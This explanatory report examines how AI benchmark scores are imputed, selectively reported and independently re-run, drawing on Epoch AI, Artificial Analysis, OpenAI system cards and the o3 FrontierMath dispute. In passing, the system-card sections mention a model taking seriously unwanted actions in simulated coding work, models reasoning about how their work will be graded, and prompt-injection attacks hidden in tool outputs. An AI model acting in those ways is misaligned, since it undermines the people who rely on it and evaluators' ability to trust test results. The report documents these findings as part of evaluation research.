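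Epoch adjusts some scores for random guessing before fitting. The adjusted score is (s − g)/(1 − g), where s is the raw score and g is the score expected from guessing. On a test with four options per question, g is 25%, so a raw score of 25% becomes 0% and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%.

Epoch also corrects for faulty questions when it knows how many there are. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so the maximum score was 57%. Epoch divides raw scores by that maximum, which turns 45% into 79%. If a model also has a score on the corrected second version, Epoch uses only that score in the fit.

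The correction for errors assumes that no model passes a faulty question. On SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit implies a maximum score of 83.6%, the correction would raise Claude Opus 5's score from 97.0% to 116%.

When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, from different levels of reasoning effort or different hosting companies, Epoch uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date. Using the highest score keeps bad hosts, such as those that roughly halved GLM-4.6's score on GPQA Diamond, from lowering a model's result.

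Taking each model's best score also favours models that people have tested in more settings, because the best of several scores is partly luck, as when a developer picks the best of several variants.

### What selective publication does to the fit

Leaving missing scores out of the sum is harmless only if they would have fallen around the same curve as the published scores, which is not the case when a developer publishes only its favourable results.

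Suppose a model's scores scatter around the fitted curves with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its developer runs eight benchmarks and publishes the four scores that are highest relative to the curves. On average, the published scores will be 3.6 points too high. Near a score of 50%, the score rises by α/4 per unit of capability, or 50 points if the slope α is 2. The model's estimated capability therefore rises by about 0.07 units.

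That is half the gap between OpenAI's o3 (2.51) and GPT-5, or about seven weeks of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models. If every developer were equally selective, all the estimated capabilities would rise by a similar amount and the order would hardly change. The bias helps developers who withhold more results than their competitors.

The index's exposure to selective reporting depends on where its scores come from. A developer cannot hide a poor result on a benchmark that Epoch runs itself, if Epoch has access to the model and chooses to test it. Of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, 13 came out between 2016 and 2022, including MMLU and GSM8K, so selective reporting by developers is more likely to distort the index values of older models than those of the newest. The external leaderboards fall in between, since some test models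 on their own initiative and others may wait for a submission.

Missing scores matter more when models specialise. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index built mainly from Claude's coding results would overrate Claude as a general model, even if nobody had hidden any results.

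The published measures of fit do not show how large these errors are. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model explains 81% of the variation on average (an R² of 0.81), but this figure compares the model's predictions with the same scores used to fit it. Hiding some of the scores and predicting them would be a better test, but it still would not reveal results that developers never released. The error bars have the same limitation, because they show how far a capability estimate can move before the fit to the published scores gets 5% worse.

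The method uses whole-benchmark averages, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its influence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* avoids this problem in a separate mathematics index by applying a similar model to the results of individual questions, but those results are not released for many benchmarks.

### Estimated scores at Artificial Analysis

For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis instead chooses a fixed set of tests, runs them itself and takes a weighted average of the scores. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Any two models with full results are therefore scored on the same tests, and neither benefits from a missing score.

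Scores go missing when an index changes its tests. Artificial Analysis removed three tests and added three others in January 2026, and its October 2026 version dropped four more. Each change leaves earlier models without some of the scores required for a total. The company then has to test them again, estimate a total or show none. For some models, especially older ones, it published a total labelled "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)".

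In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which used some of these estimates to study how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of capability with less computation. The usual figure came from a 2024 study of data up to 2023, which found that the computation needed for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) fell by a factor of about three each year.

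The MIRI researcher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with Artificial Analysis' index and set thresholds every 5 points from 5 to 65. For each threshold, the researcher kept every model that reached it with less computation than any earlier model had. A line through those models, with computation on a logarithmic scale, gave the yearly rate of decline in the computation needed. Averaging the lines with subjective weights gave a decline of 1.76 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 57, rounded up to 60 in the title. The median line gave a factor of 16.

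An estimated index score can distort a trend line of the operations needed to reach a score threshold, because it determines which thresholds a model has reached. Suppose an early model reached a threshold with 10^25 operations in March 2023 and a later one reached it with 10^24 in March 2024. The decline is tenfold a year. If the early model's score was too high and the first model to reach the threshold was actually another one, which used 10^25 operations in September 2023, the same decline took six months and the yearly rate is a hundredfold. The overestimated score made the line too flat, and an underestimated score could make it too steep.

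The researcher listed the problem among the analysis's limitations. It was unclear how Artificial Analysis had made the estimates, its data interface did not clearly mark them, and the analysis had not removed them. So imputation that Artificial Analysis disclosed on its website became silent for anyone who downloaded the numbers.

In the comments, YafahEdelman, who refers to the Epoch index's makers as "we", objected that this was a potentially significant issue that deserved more attention, because the early part of each trend line came from "a source we know nothing about". The researcher agreed that it might be significant but thought the estimated scores looked reasonable. A recalculation starting from July 2024, when most models had real test results, gave a median factor of 17 and a weighted factor of 71.

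That reply is fairly strong evidence that the estimates did not create the fast decline, since leaving out the older models raised the weighted result. Removing the estimates themselves would have been a stronger test, because a cutoff date drops some measured scores and may keep some estimated ones.

YafahEdelman also pointed out a mistake in the post, which had claimed that Epoch often calculated its index from only two scores per model. Epoch requires at least four. The researcher had looked at the table of Epoch's own runs but missed the table of external ones, and corrected the text.

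### What else moved the 60-fold figure

Another commenter blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing them lowered the weighted factor from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The commenter accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but thought the drop in the weighted factor was large for two data points.

Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method with Epoch's capability values, which involve no filled-in scores, and got a lower median factor of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix. The two analyses also used different models, so the difference between 10 and 16 can't be attributed to the filled-in scores alone.

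Prices have fallen more slowly than the 60-fold figure suggests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used data from the same two organisations and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This is the cost of running a model rather than training it, so it does not contradict the MIRI result, but the MIRI researcher took it as a reason to lean towards lower rates. The post's overall estimate was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

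### Whether the labels have changed

The label was still in use in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' Japanese page for GPT-4, *GPT-4の知能、性能、料金の分析*, lists 7 points for the model under version 4.3.2 of the index, with an asterisk and a note that the figure is an estimate. A copy of the English page, *GPT-4 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, shows "N/A" instead.

The move to version 5 seems to have replaced many old totals with blanks. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) explains how he copies the scores into his online gallery of model designs. On 2 November 2026, 87 of his 110 entries had a matching page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. He records the others as N/A, even if they had a total under version 4.3.2. When a page shows an estimate, he copies it, so the company's estimates can still spread to other sites.

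Leaving a score blank is more honest than filling it in with an unexplained estimate, but it makes comparisons over long periods harder. An analyst repeating the MIRI study with version 5 would have far fewer old models to work with.

The data interface may still not distinguish measured scores from estimated ones. The sample response in Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* gives Claude Opus 5.5's index as 59.1 and includes the index version, but it has no field for whether the score is measured or estimated. The company has tested this model, so responses for untested models could include a marker.

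The version number matters as much as the label. GPT-4 had 21.5 points in the MIRI data but 7 under version 4.3.2. The post also predicted the least computation needed to reach 65 points by September 2026, a level that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had passed a year earlier with 65.9. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer and stronger model, has 59.1 under version 5. Checking the prediction against the current index therefore requires converting the scale first.

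### Dropping the estimated cells

A reader who has the table behind an index can test how much the index depends on imputation. They can mark every cell as measured, reported by the developer, estimated or empty, then delete the estimated cells and recalculate.

A recalculated ranking should compare two models only on benchmarks where both have real scores. Averaging each model's remaining scores would bring back the original problem of comparing averages over different benchmarks. If a site had filled in the three predicted scores for Grok 3 Think and GPT 5.1, deleting them and averaging the rest would put Grok ahead again. On the two benchmarks where both have real scores, GPT 5.1 leads 91.4 to 89.0, so its lead does not depend on the predictions.

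A reader can check a trend by refitting the line without the estimated points. If the estimates aren't labeled, removing the most doubtful models is a rough substitute. In the MIRI analysis, GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, and Artificial Analysis has since marked GPT-4's score as an estimate in a later version of its index. Leaving out those four lines changes the median factor only from 16 to 17 but raises the weighted factor from 57 to about 136.

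The same table shows that the line for 45 points has far more influence. It covers six models released within seven months and implies a decline by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Removing only that line lowers the weighted factor from 57 to about 25. The decline is still rapid after either deletion, but the figure of 60 depends on including the line for 45 points.

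## What developers and benchmark authors disclose

A reader can drop estimated scores from an index only if the publisher has labeled them. Most other checks for missing runs also depend on what the publisher wrote down. Several researchers have therefore surveyed benchmark papers, product announcements and safety reports without rerunning any tests. These surveys can show that a document omits a fact, but not whether anyone excluded a run.

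### Twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. They write that they spent an afternoon looking for the reason and still did not know which score to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they scored twelve well-known papers on how fully each one describes its own tests. Eight introduce agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to do a task in several steps. The other four introduce older static benchmarks such as MMLU, in which a model answers a question or writes a short program.

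The audit scores each paper on up to five fields. A field gets 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The paper's overall score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What the paper has to state | Agent average | Static average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software around the model, tools, stopping rule, exact test environment | 0.44 | – |
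| Inference settings | Model, sampling settings, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The harness field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, slightly raises the agent papers' average, because they average 0.44 on that field, which is above their overall average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think it lowers the average. Without that field, the agent papers would average 0.36. The gap comes from cost, benchmark identity and the failure breakdown.

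The failure breakdown matters most for missing runs. Without it, a reader who sees a score of 40% can't tell whether the remaining 60% were all wrong answers or include crashes that the evaluator counted as failures. For full credit, a paper has to name the kinds of failure, such as refusals, timeouts and tool errors, count each kind and link the counts to tasks or groups of tasks. Only the papers for AgentBench, HumanEval and MBPP did this. AgentBench's paper, for example, gives the share of runs in each of its eight environments that exceeded the context limit, used an invalid format, chose an invalid action or reached the task limit. Four papers got partial credit and five got none, including the original SWE-bench paper, which discusses typical errors without counting them.

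Even full credit doesn't rule out exclusions, since a run that someone deleted before scoring won't appear in any category.

One auditor scored each paper once, and the failure-breakdown scores seem the least reliable. The written rules give no credit for discussing errors without counts, yet four papers received 0.5 for doing only that. Applying the rule strictly would lower the agent papers' average in this field from 0.31 to about 0.13. OSWorld and MLE-bench both got zero, but the auditor scored them from their abstracts and code repositories because the web versions of the full papers failed to load. If both papers contain a full breakdown, the average would instead rise to 0.56.

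The overall result is less sensitive to these changes. Either one would leave the agent papers' total between about 0.34 and 0.43, still far below the static papers' total. But these papers introduce benchmarks, so their scores are weak evidence of what developers disclose when they later use those benchmarks.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also warn of "silent subsetting", in which an evaluator runs part of a benchmark and reports the result as if it covered the whole. Cost is a plausible motive, because running a model on all 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench can cost thousands of dollars. They found no false statements in the twelve papers, and every score of zero was for information left out.

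### Benchmarks in model announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 different benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in only one release.

Each of those 89 benchmarks gives only one data point, which is too few for a benchmark series. A benchmark that only one developer used can at best track that developer's own models. The most common benchmark, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

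The only denominator up to 139 that fits all three of those percentages is 94, which gives 44, 23 and 15 releases, so they can't be shares of all 139 releases or of the 112 that highlighted any benchmark. Baack and colleagues treated different sizes of a model as one release in their analysis, which probably explains the smaller number. If 94 is right, both releases report AIME 2025 in only 22% of possible pairs. Even those pairs may not be comparable, because the dataset usually groups variants of a metric, such as pass@1, under the same benchmark name.

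None of this proves selective reporting. The survey covered announcements but not system cards, so a result that seems missing may be in the system card. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the releases to include. The sample also includes image, audio and video models, which need different tests from chatbots. A low score that appears in the system card but not in the announcement would be better evidence of selective reporting than a benchmark missing from both.

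### Safety results and the models behind them

Baack and colleagues found that none of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Developers usually report safety and bias results in system cards, which fewer people read.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish safety results as numbers, and six compare them with earlier versions' results. Only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and no company gives outsiders a way to confirm that customers are using the version it tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't connect the two. Six companies' terms also restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing uses, so outsiders may not be free to test the models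 themselves.

Anthropic reports some of its dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal model versions, including some without safeguards. This is cautious, but the published score may come from a version that nobody outside the company can use, and the other versions' scores are left out.

Documents for other models can be less detailed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety sections often contain general warnings without a test method or any observed failures. How much a card discloses depends on the developer and hardly at all on the model's popularity. In a case study of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the release post mentioned a safety review but gave no concrete findings, which left readers no score to check for excluded runs.

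### One safety measure across OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has long tested whether its models produce content that its policies forbid, such as harassment or instructions for violence, but it has changed the test it uses.

| Document | Test set | Scoring and categories |
|---|---|---|
| Early safety evaluations | A standard set and a harder "challenge" set | Software checks for unsafe answers and for needless refusals |
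| Cards before GPT-5.6 | "Production Benchmarks", with difficult conversations modeled on real use | Main score is the share of answers that are not unsafe |
| GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | Production Benchmarks | Hate and harassment merged, "violence" renamed "gore" |
| GPT-6 Astra summary, September 2026 | Requests from real use and from people hired to attack the model | Comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol |

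OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company introduced the Production Benchmarks because models had nearly reached the top of the standard set. It also warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare the scores in its table with scores from elsewhere. Copying one number from each card is therefore not a valid way to build a series.

Merging two categories changes the denominator. Suppose a model passed 90% of 100 harassment prompts and 98% of 300 hate prompts. Pooling the prompts gives 96%, while averaging the two scores gives 94%. A reader who knows only the old percentages can't calculate a score comparable to the new one. The change from "violence" to "gore" only renamed the category, but a program that matches categories by name would record one test as dropped and another as new.

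OpenAI avoids part of the problem by giving scores for several older models in the same table. But those scores come from the latest versions of the models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. If GPT-5.5 scored 95% in its own card and 92% in the next, the drop could come from the new test, from an update to the model or from chance.

The choice of prompts also favors newer models. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A new model with the same overall failure rate could score higher on them because it fails on different prompts.

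OpenAI describes Astra's responses as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the mixture of requests it used may not be the same test. System cards can also change after publication. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the alignment section and changed the name and content of a section on models that reason about how their work will be graded.

### Refusals counted as correct answers

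OpenAI also discloses an imputation in the GPT-5.6 card. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Models sometimes refuse or give a deliberately incomplete answer, so OpenAI reports both the original score and a score that counts all such responses as correct. GPT-5.4 scored 65% originally and 83.8% with those responses counted as correct.

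If the first count treated every refusal and incomplete answer as wrong, these made up 18.8% of the responses. Leaving them out gives a complete-case score of 65/81.2, or 80%. OpenAI compares scores on this test with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.4 therefore scored well below the baseline, level with it or above it, depending on how the evaluator handled refusals.

OpenAI uses the more cautious second score to conclude that GPT-5.6 Terra, at 84.1%, is above the baseline. The chart is less consistent because its score for GPT-5.4 does not account for refusals. OpenAI notes in the text that this makes GPT-5.4 look low. A reader who missed the note could see a 19-point rise from GPT-5.4 to Terra, when the rise on the adjusted measure was 0.3 points.

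### Tasks and scores missing from the GPT-5.6 card

Some of the card's other gaps can be counted fully, while others are unexplained. The most useful disclosure concerns FrontierCyber, the security firm Irregular's test of finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Some devices were unavailable, so the number of challenges differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205, or 5.4%. If Sol's 197 challenges were all among GPT-5.5's 205, Sol would score 9.3% on the full set if it failed the other eight and 13.2% if it solved them, so it would rank above GPT-5.5 in either case.

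On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges, with three attempts at each, citing "infrastructure challenges". OpenAI discloses how many challenges it excluded but not which ones. A model that passed 80% of its attempts on the 34 would score between 68% and 83% on the full set.

OpenAI also replaced its set of hacking puzzles with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, and reports 96.7% for Sol. One pass over 63 puzzles can't produce that score, since 61 successes give 96.8%. A plain average over repeated attempts could produce it, but only with at least ten complete passes. The score could also come from a smaller denominator, such as 58 out of 60. The test description doesn't include the number of attempts, so readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

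A test of whether models can control their written reasoning leaves out one type of instruction "for technical reasons". The text gives the number of remaining types as nine, but the chart caption gives it as eight. A table on attacks hidden in search results and tool outputs has no score for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and Sol 0.910. The accompanying text doesn't explain why the score is missing.

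OpenAI also retired two tests of AI research ability. It says models had nearly reached the top score on one, and that some problems in the other were impossible under the test conditions. These are good reasons to replace a test, but readers can no longer follow the trend on the old one.

The card does publish unfavorable results. On severe biological requests, the share of answers that were not unsafe fell from 0.958 for GPT-5.5 to 0.943 for Sol. Sol also took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work. These results don't explain the blank cell, but they are a reason not to assume that every gap in the card is an attempt to hide something.

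### Reporting items that would reveal an exclusion

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a short file that an evaluator's software would write automatically after each evaluation. It would record the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the score and the number of failures in each of six categories: refusals, loops, tool errors, environment errors, timeouts and wrong results.

With these numbers, a reader can check whether the runs add up. If an evaluator reports 500 tasks with one attempt each and a score of 70%, there should be 150 failures. If the six categories add up to 138, 12 runs are unaccounted for. The reader has to do this sum because the template's checking program tests only whether each entry is present and has the right type.

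The sum would not reveal a crashed run that the harness restarted, because only the final attempt enters the totals. Nor would it reveal tasks that the evaluator removed from the stated total. A fuller report would need these items:

| Item | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark, tasks run and names of those omitted | Dropped tasks |
| Attempts started, including restarts | Crashed runs that the harness replaced |
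| Passes, failures, refusals and errors | Runs left out of the average |
| Value given to each refusal or error | Imputation |
| Exact model version and number of versions tested | Unpublished variants |
| Version of the grader and date of the test | Results rescored under a different rule |

The template covers the third and sixth items and parts of the first and fifth. Abraham and Bucknall mention two other standards from 2025: STREAM, for reports on frontier capabilities, including chemical and biological ones, and Audit Cards, for describing the context and methods of an evaluation. Whichever standard a developer adopts, an auditor looking for missing runs should check for the items in the table, because a report can describe its methods at length without giving the number of attempts.

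*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects published results from many developers in one format, with an identifier for each evaluation and a field for its date. This makes it easier to notice when a developer reported a test for one model but not the next, though it can't recover a score the developer never published.

### What secrecy can justify

OpenAI gives several reasons for withholding detail. Its internal report on safeguards contains information that could help attackers. OpenAI also keeps its scenarios for new biological threats private, though it has shared them with selected outsiders. The 60 laboratory questions are unpublished too, which prevents models from learning the answers in training.

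These are good reasons to withhold questions, answers, laboratory procedures and attack plans, as well as complete run logs that quote such material. They don't apply to the number of runs that an evaluator planned, finished, restarted or excluded, since an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that six challenges failed to start. For example, OpenAI's own card gives exact counts for FrontierCyber without describing how to carry out the attacks.

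Some counts are more sensitive, such as refusal rates for individual weapons topics, which could show an attacker where a model's safeguards are weakest. A developer could publish the total for the whole test and give the breakdown only to an outside auditor. For a private test, it could also give every question a code number and list the codes missing for each model. Readers could then check whether two models were tested on the same questions without seeing the questions.

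## Independent re-runs and the reliability of audits

An auditor can learn from documents how a developer says it counted its runs, but has to run the benchmark again to find out whether anyone else would get the same score. A *reproduction* repeats a published evaluation using its stated method. An *independent re-evaluation* is a new test of the same model by a body that did not develop it, often using its own method. A lower score in a reproduction casts doubt on the published score, but a lower score in a re-evaluation may be due only to a difference in method.

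To reproduce a result, the auditor needs the same model version, tasks, harness, budget and grader. The budget includes the time and token limits, the level of reasoning effort and the number of attempts. A mismatch in any of these can change the score even if nobody has excluded a run.

### A four-point gap on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Suppose a developer reports 84% and an auditor gets 80%, which is 166 correct answers against 158. The two scores have standard errors of 2.6 and 2.8 points. If the auditor treats the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

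√(0.84 × 0.16/198 + 0.80 × 0.20/198) ≈ 3.9 points

The gap is therefore about one standard error. Under this assumption, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time, so the auditor can't say that the score failed to reproduce.

The auditor can't say that the result did reproduce, either, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +12 points. A developer with the same 158 correct answers could have reached 84% by leaving ten failures out of the denominator (158/188), and this test would not detect it. The test would detect the omission only if at least about 17 of the 40 failures were left out.

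Treating the runs as independent also wastes information, because both used the same questions. If the set happens to suit the model, it suits both runs, and that luck cancels out of the difference. In the formula SE² = B/T + W/(Tk), the term for differences between tasks drops out. With k₁ attempts per question in one test and k₂ in the other, what remains is

SE(gap)² = (W/T)(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

where W is the average variance between repeated attempts at the same question. If a model gave the same answer every time, W would be zero, and even a gap of one question would need an explanation.

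When the developer's run and the re-run each have one outcome per question, the auditor can set aside the questions on which they agree. Let b be the number of questions that only the developer's run got right and c the number that only the re-run got right. If the model and method are the same, each disagreement is equally likely to count toward b or c. McNemar's test checks whether the observed split is consistent with this. In all four rows below, b and c differ by eight questions.

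| Questions with different outcomes | b | c | Standard error of the gap | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 33 | 25 | 3.8 points | 0.36 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 points | 0.12 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 1.7 points | 0.04 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.4 points | 0.008 |

The first row is roughly what would happen if every question were equally hard for the model, and its standard error is almost the same as the independent test's. In the last row, the re-run lost eight questions and gained none, which would rarely happen by chance.

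An auditor can't run this test if the developer publishes only a total, but can still repeat their own run. If 16 runs average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer's single run at 84% is 1.9 standard errors from that average, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Epoch AI says evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on benchmarks like GPQA Diamond. It found a six-point spread across prompts and settings, and about the same spread when it repeated the test without changing anything. A single re-run is therefore weak evidence about a gap of a few points.

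### Epoch AI's check of eight models

Epoch AI has compared published GPQA Diamond scores with those from its own runs for eight models. It chose the best-performing model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
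| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error. None of the differences was close to significant (the lowest p-value was 0.32), and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

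The standard errors look too wide for this comparison. All eight differences are within one standard error, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the standard errors were right. If Epoch averaged at least eight runs, variation between runs could contribute no more than about 1.3 points to any of the standard errors. The rest would have to come from the choice of questions, which should not affect the differences because the developers used the same questions. Epoch's test also leaves out the random variation in the developers' own scores, which on its own would make the standard errors too narrow.

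Mistral did not publish a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used a third-party result that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six are higher than Epoch's. The average difference across the seven is 1.1 points, or about two questions. If the differences were random, at least six of seven would fall on the same side about one time in eight. A slightly better prompt could also explain the pattern, so it is not evidence of misconduct.

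These results are reassuring about GPQA Diamond, an easy benchmark to repeat. It requires no tools or virtual machine, so there are fewer ways to lose a run than in a coding test. Epoch warns that the result may not hold for other benchmarks, and that any systematic error in its own method would go unnoticed.

### How much the harness matters

Changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. At pass rates of around 65%, chance gives the difference between two independent runs over 500 tasks a standard error of only 3 points. An auditor who used a different harness could therefore find a gap of three and a half to five standard errors even if every run was accounted for.

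Epoch AI finds that the harness matters most for weaker models. It recommends a standard harness for comparing models, but thinks that measuring a model's best performance requires a leading product such as Claude Code. Adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test. Epoch significantly upgraded the harness it uses for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so differences between its older and newer scores may reflect the new harness as well as any change in the models.

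One safeguard is to test the harness on a known result first. The Center for AI Safety did this before publishing the scores in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results with OpenAI's Codex harness, and it found and fixed several problems in the surrounding software during its first large runs. The check works best with a model other than the one in dispute, because an auditor who adjusts a harness until it returns the disputed score will also reproduce any exaggeration in that score.

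### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known failed re-run concerns o3, which OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the model scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that existing models scored under 2% and that OpenAI had got over 25% internally with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation on each problem.

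OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own results on April 18 and found that o3 scored about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025. With sets of those sizes, the 15-point gap between their scores is about four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

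Epoch offered three possible explanations: a more powerful internal harness at OpenAI, more computation, and the different set of problems. The different problems can't explain the whole gap if Epoch's 290 included all of OpenAI's 180. The released model solved about 29 of the 290, and even if all 29 were among the 180, it would have scored only 16% on them, leaving nine points unexplained.

OpenAI said it had released a different product. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that the company described the released o3 as tuned for speed. A note dated April 16 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* supports OpenAI's account. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, had tested o3 in December, and OpenAI confirmed to it that the released version was different from the one it had tested.

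BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. OpenAI had therefore published both figures, although it emphasized the higher one in its livestream.

None of these explanations involves excluded runs, and no public evidence suggests that there were any. But a single pass over 180 problems would give 25.0% or 25.6%, so the 25.2% score must come from repeated runs or a different number of problems. Epoch could not check which, because it had not been involved in OpenAI's tests. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment on a similar gap for o3-mini: "We lack full insight into their methods."

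The dispute would be hard to settle now. The released o3 differs from the December version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and goals by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for one model on this benchmark on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

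In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are each harness's best result, reached at different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses run at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Even with no reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter scores 34 points higher than the Standard harness's best result.

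OpenAI had argued for such a change in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says each change helped but reports a score only for the two together, so readers can't tell how many points each added.

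OpenAI recommends using the settings that its customers get. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and it now reports scores from both setups, clearly labeled. Either setup is reasonable for its purpose, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

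ARC Prize also excludes some runs from its efficiency figures, and discloses this. Its finding that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens covers only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. The human baseline for each level is likewise the median number of actions among people who completed it, which excludes anyone who gave up.

### Who controls an outside evaluation

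METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, so the evaluation was only partly independent. METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the publication for confidential information rather than for its conclusions about safety or risk.

OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish the parts that relied only on information that is now public.

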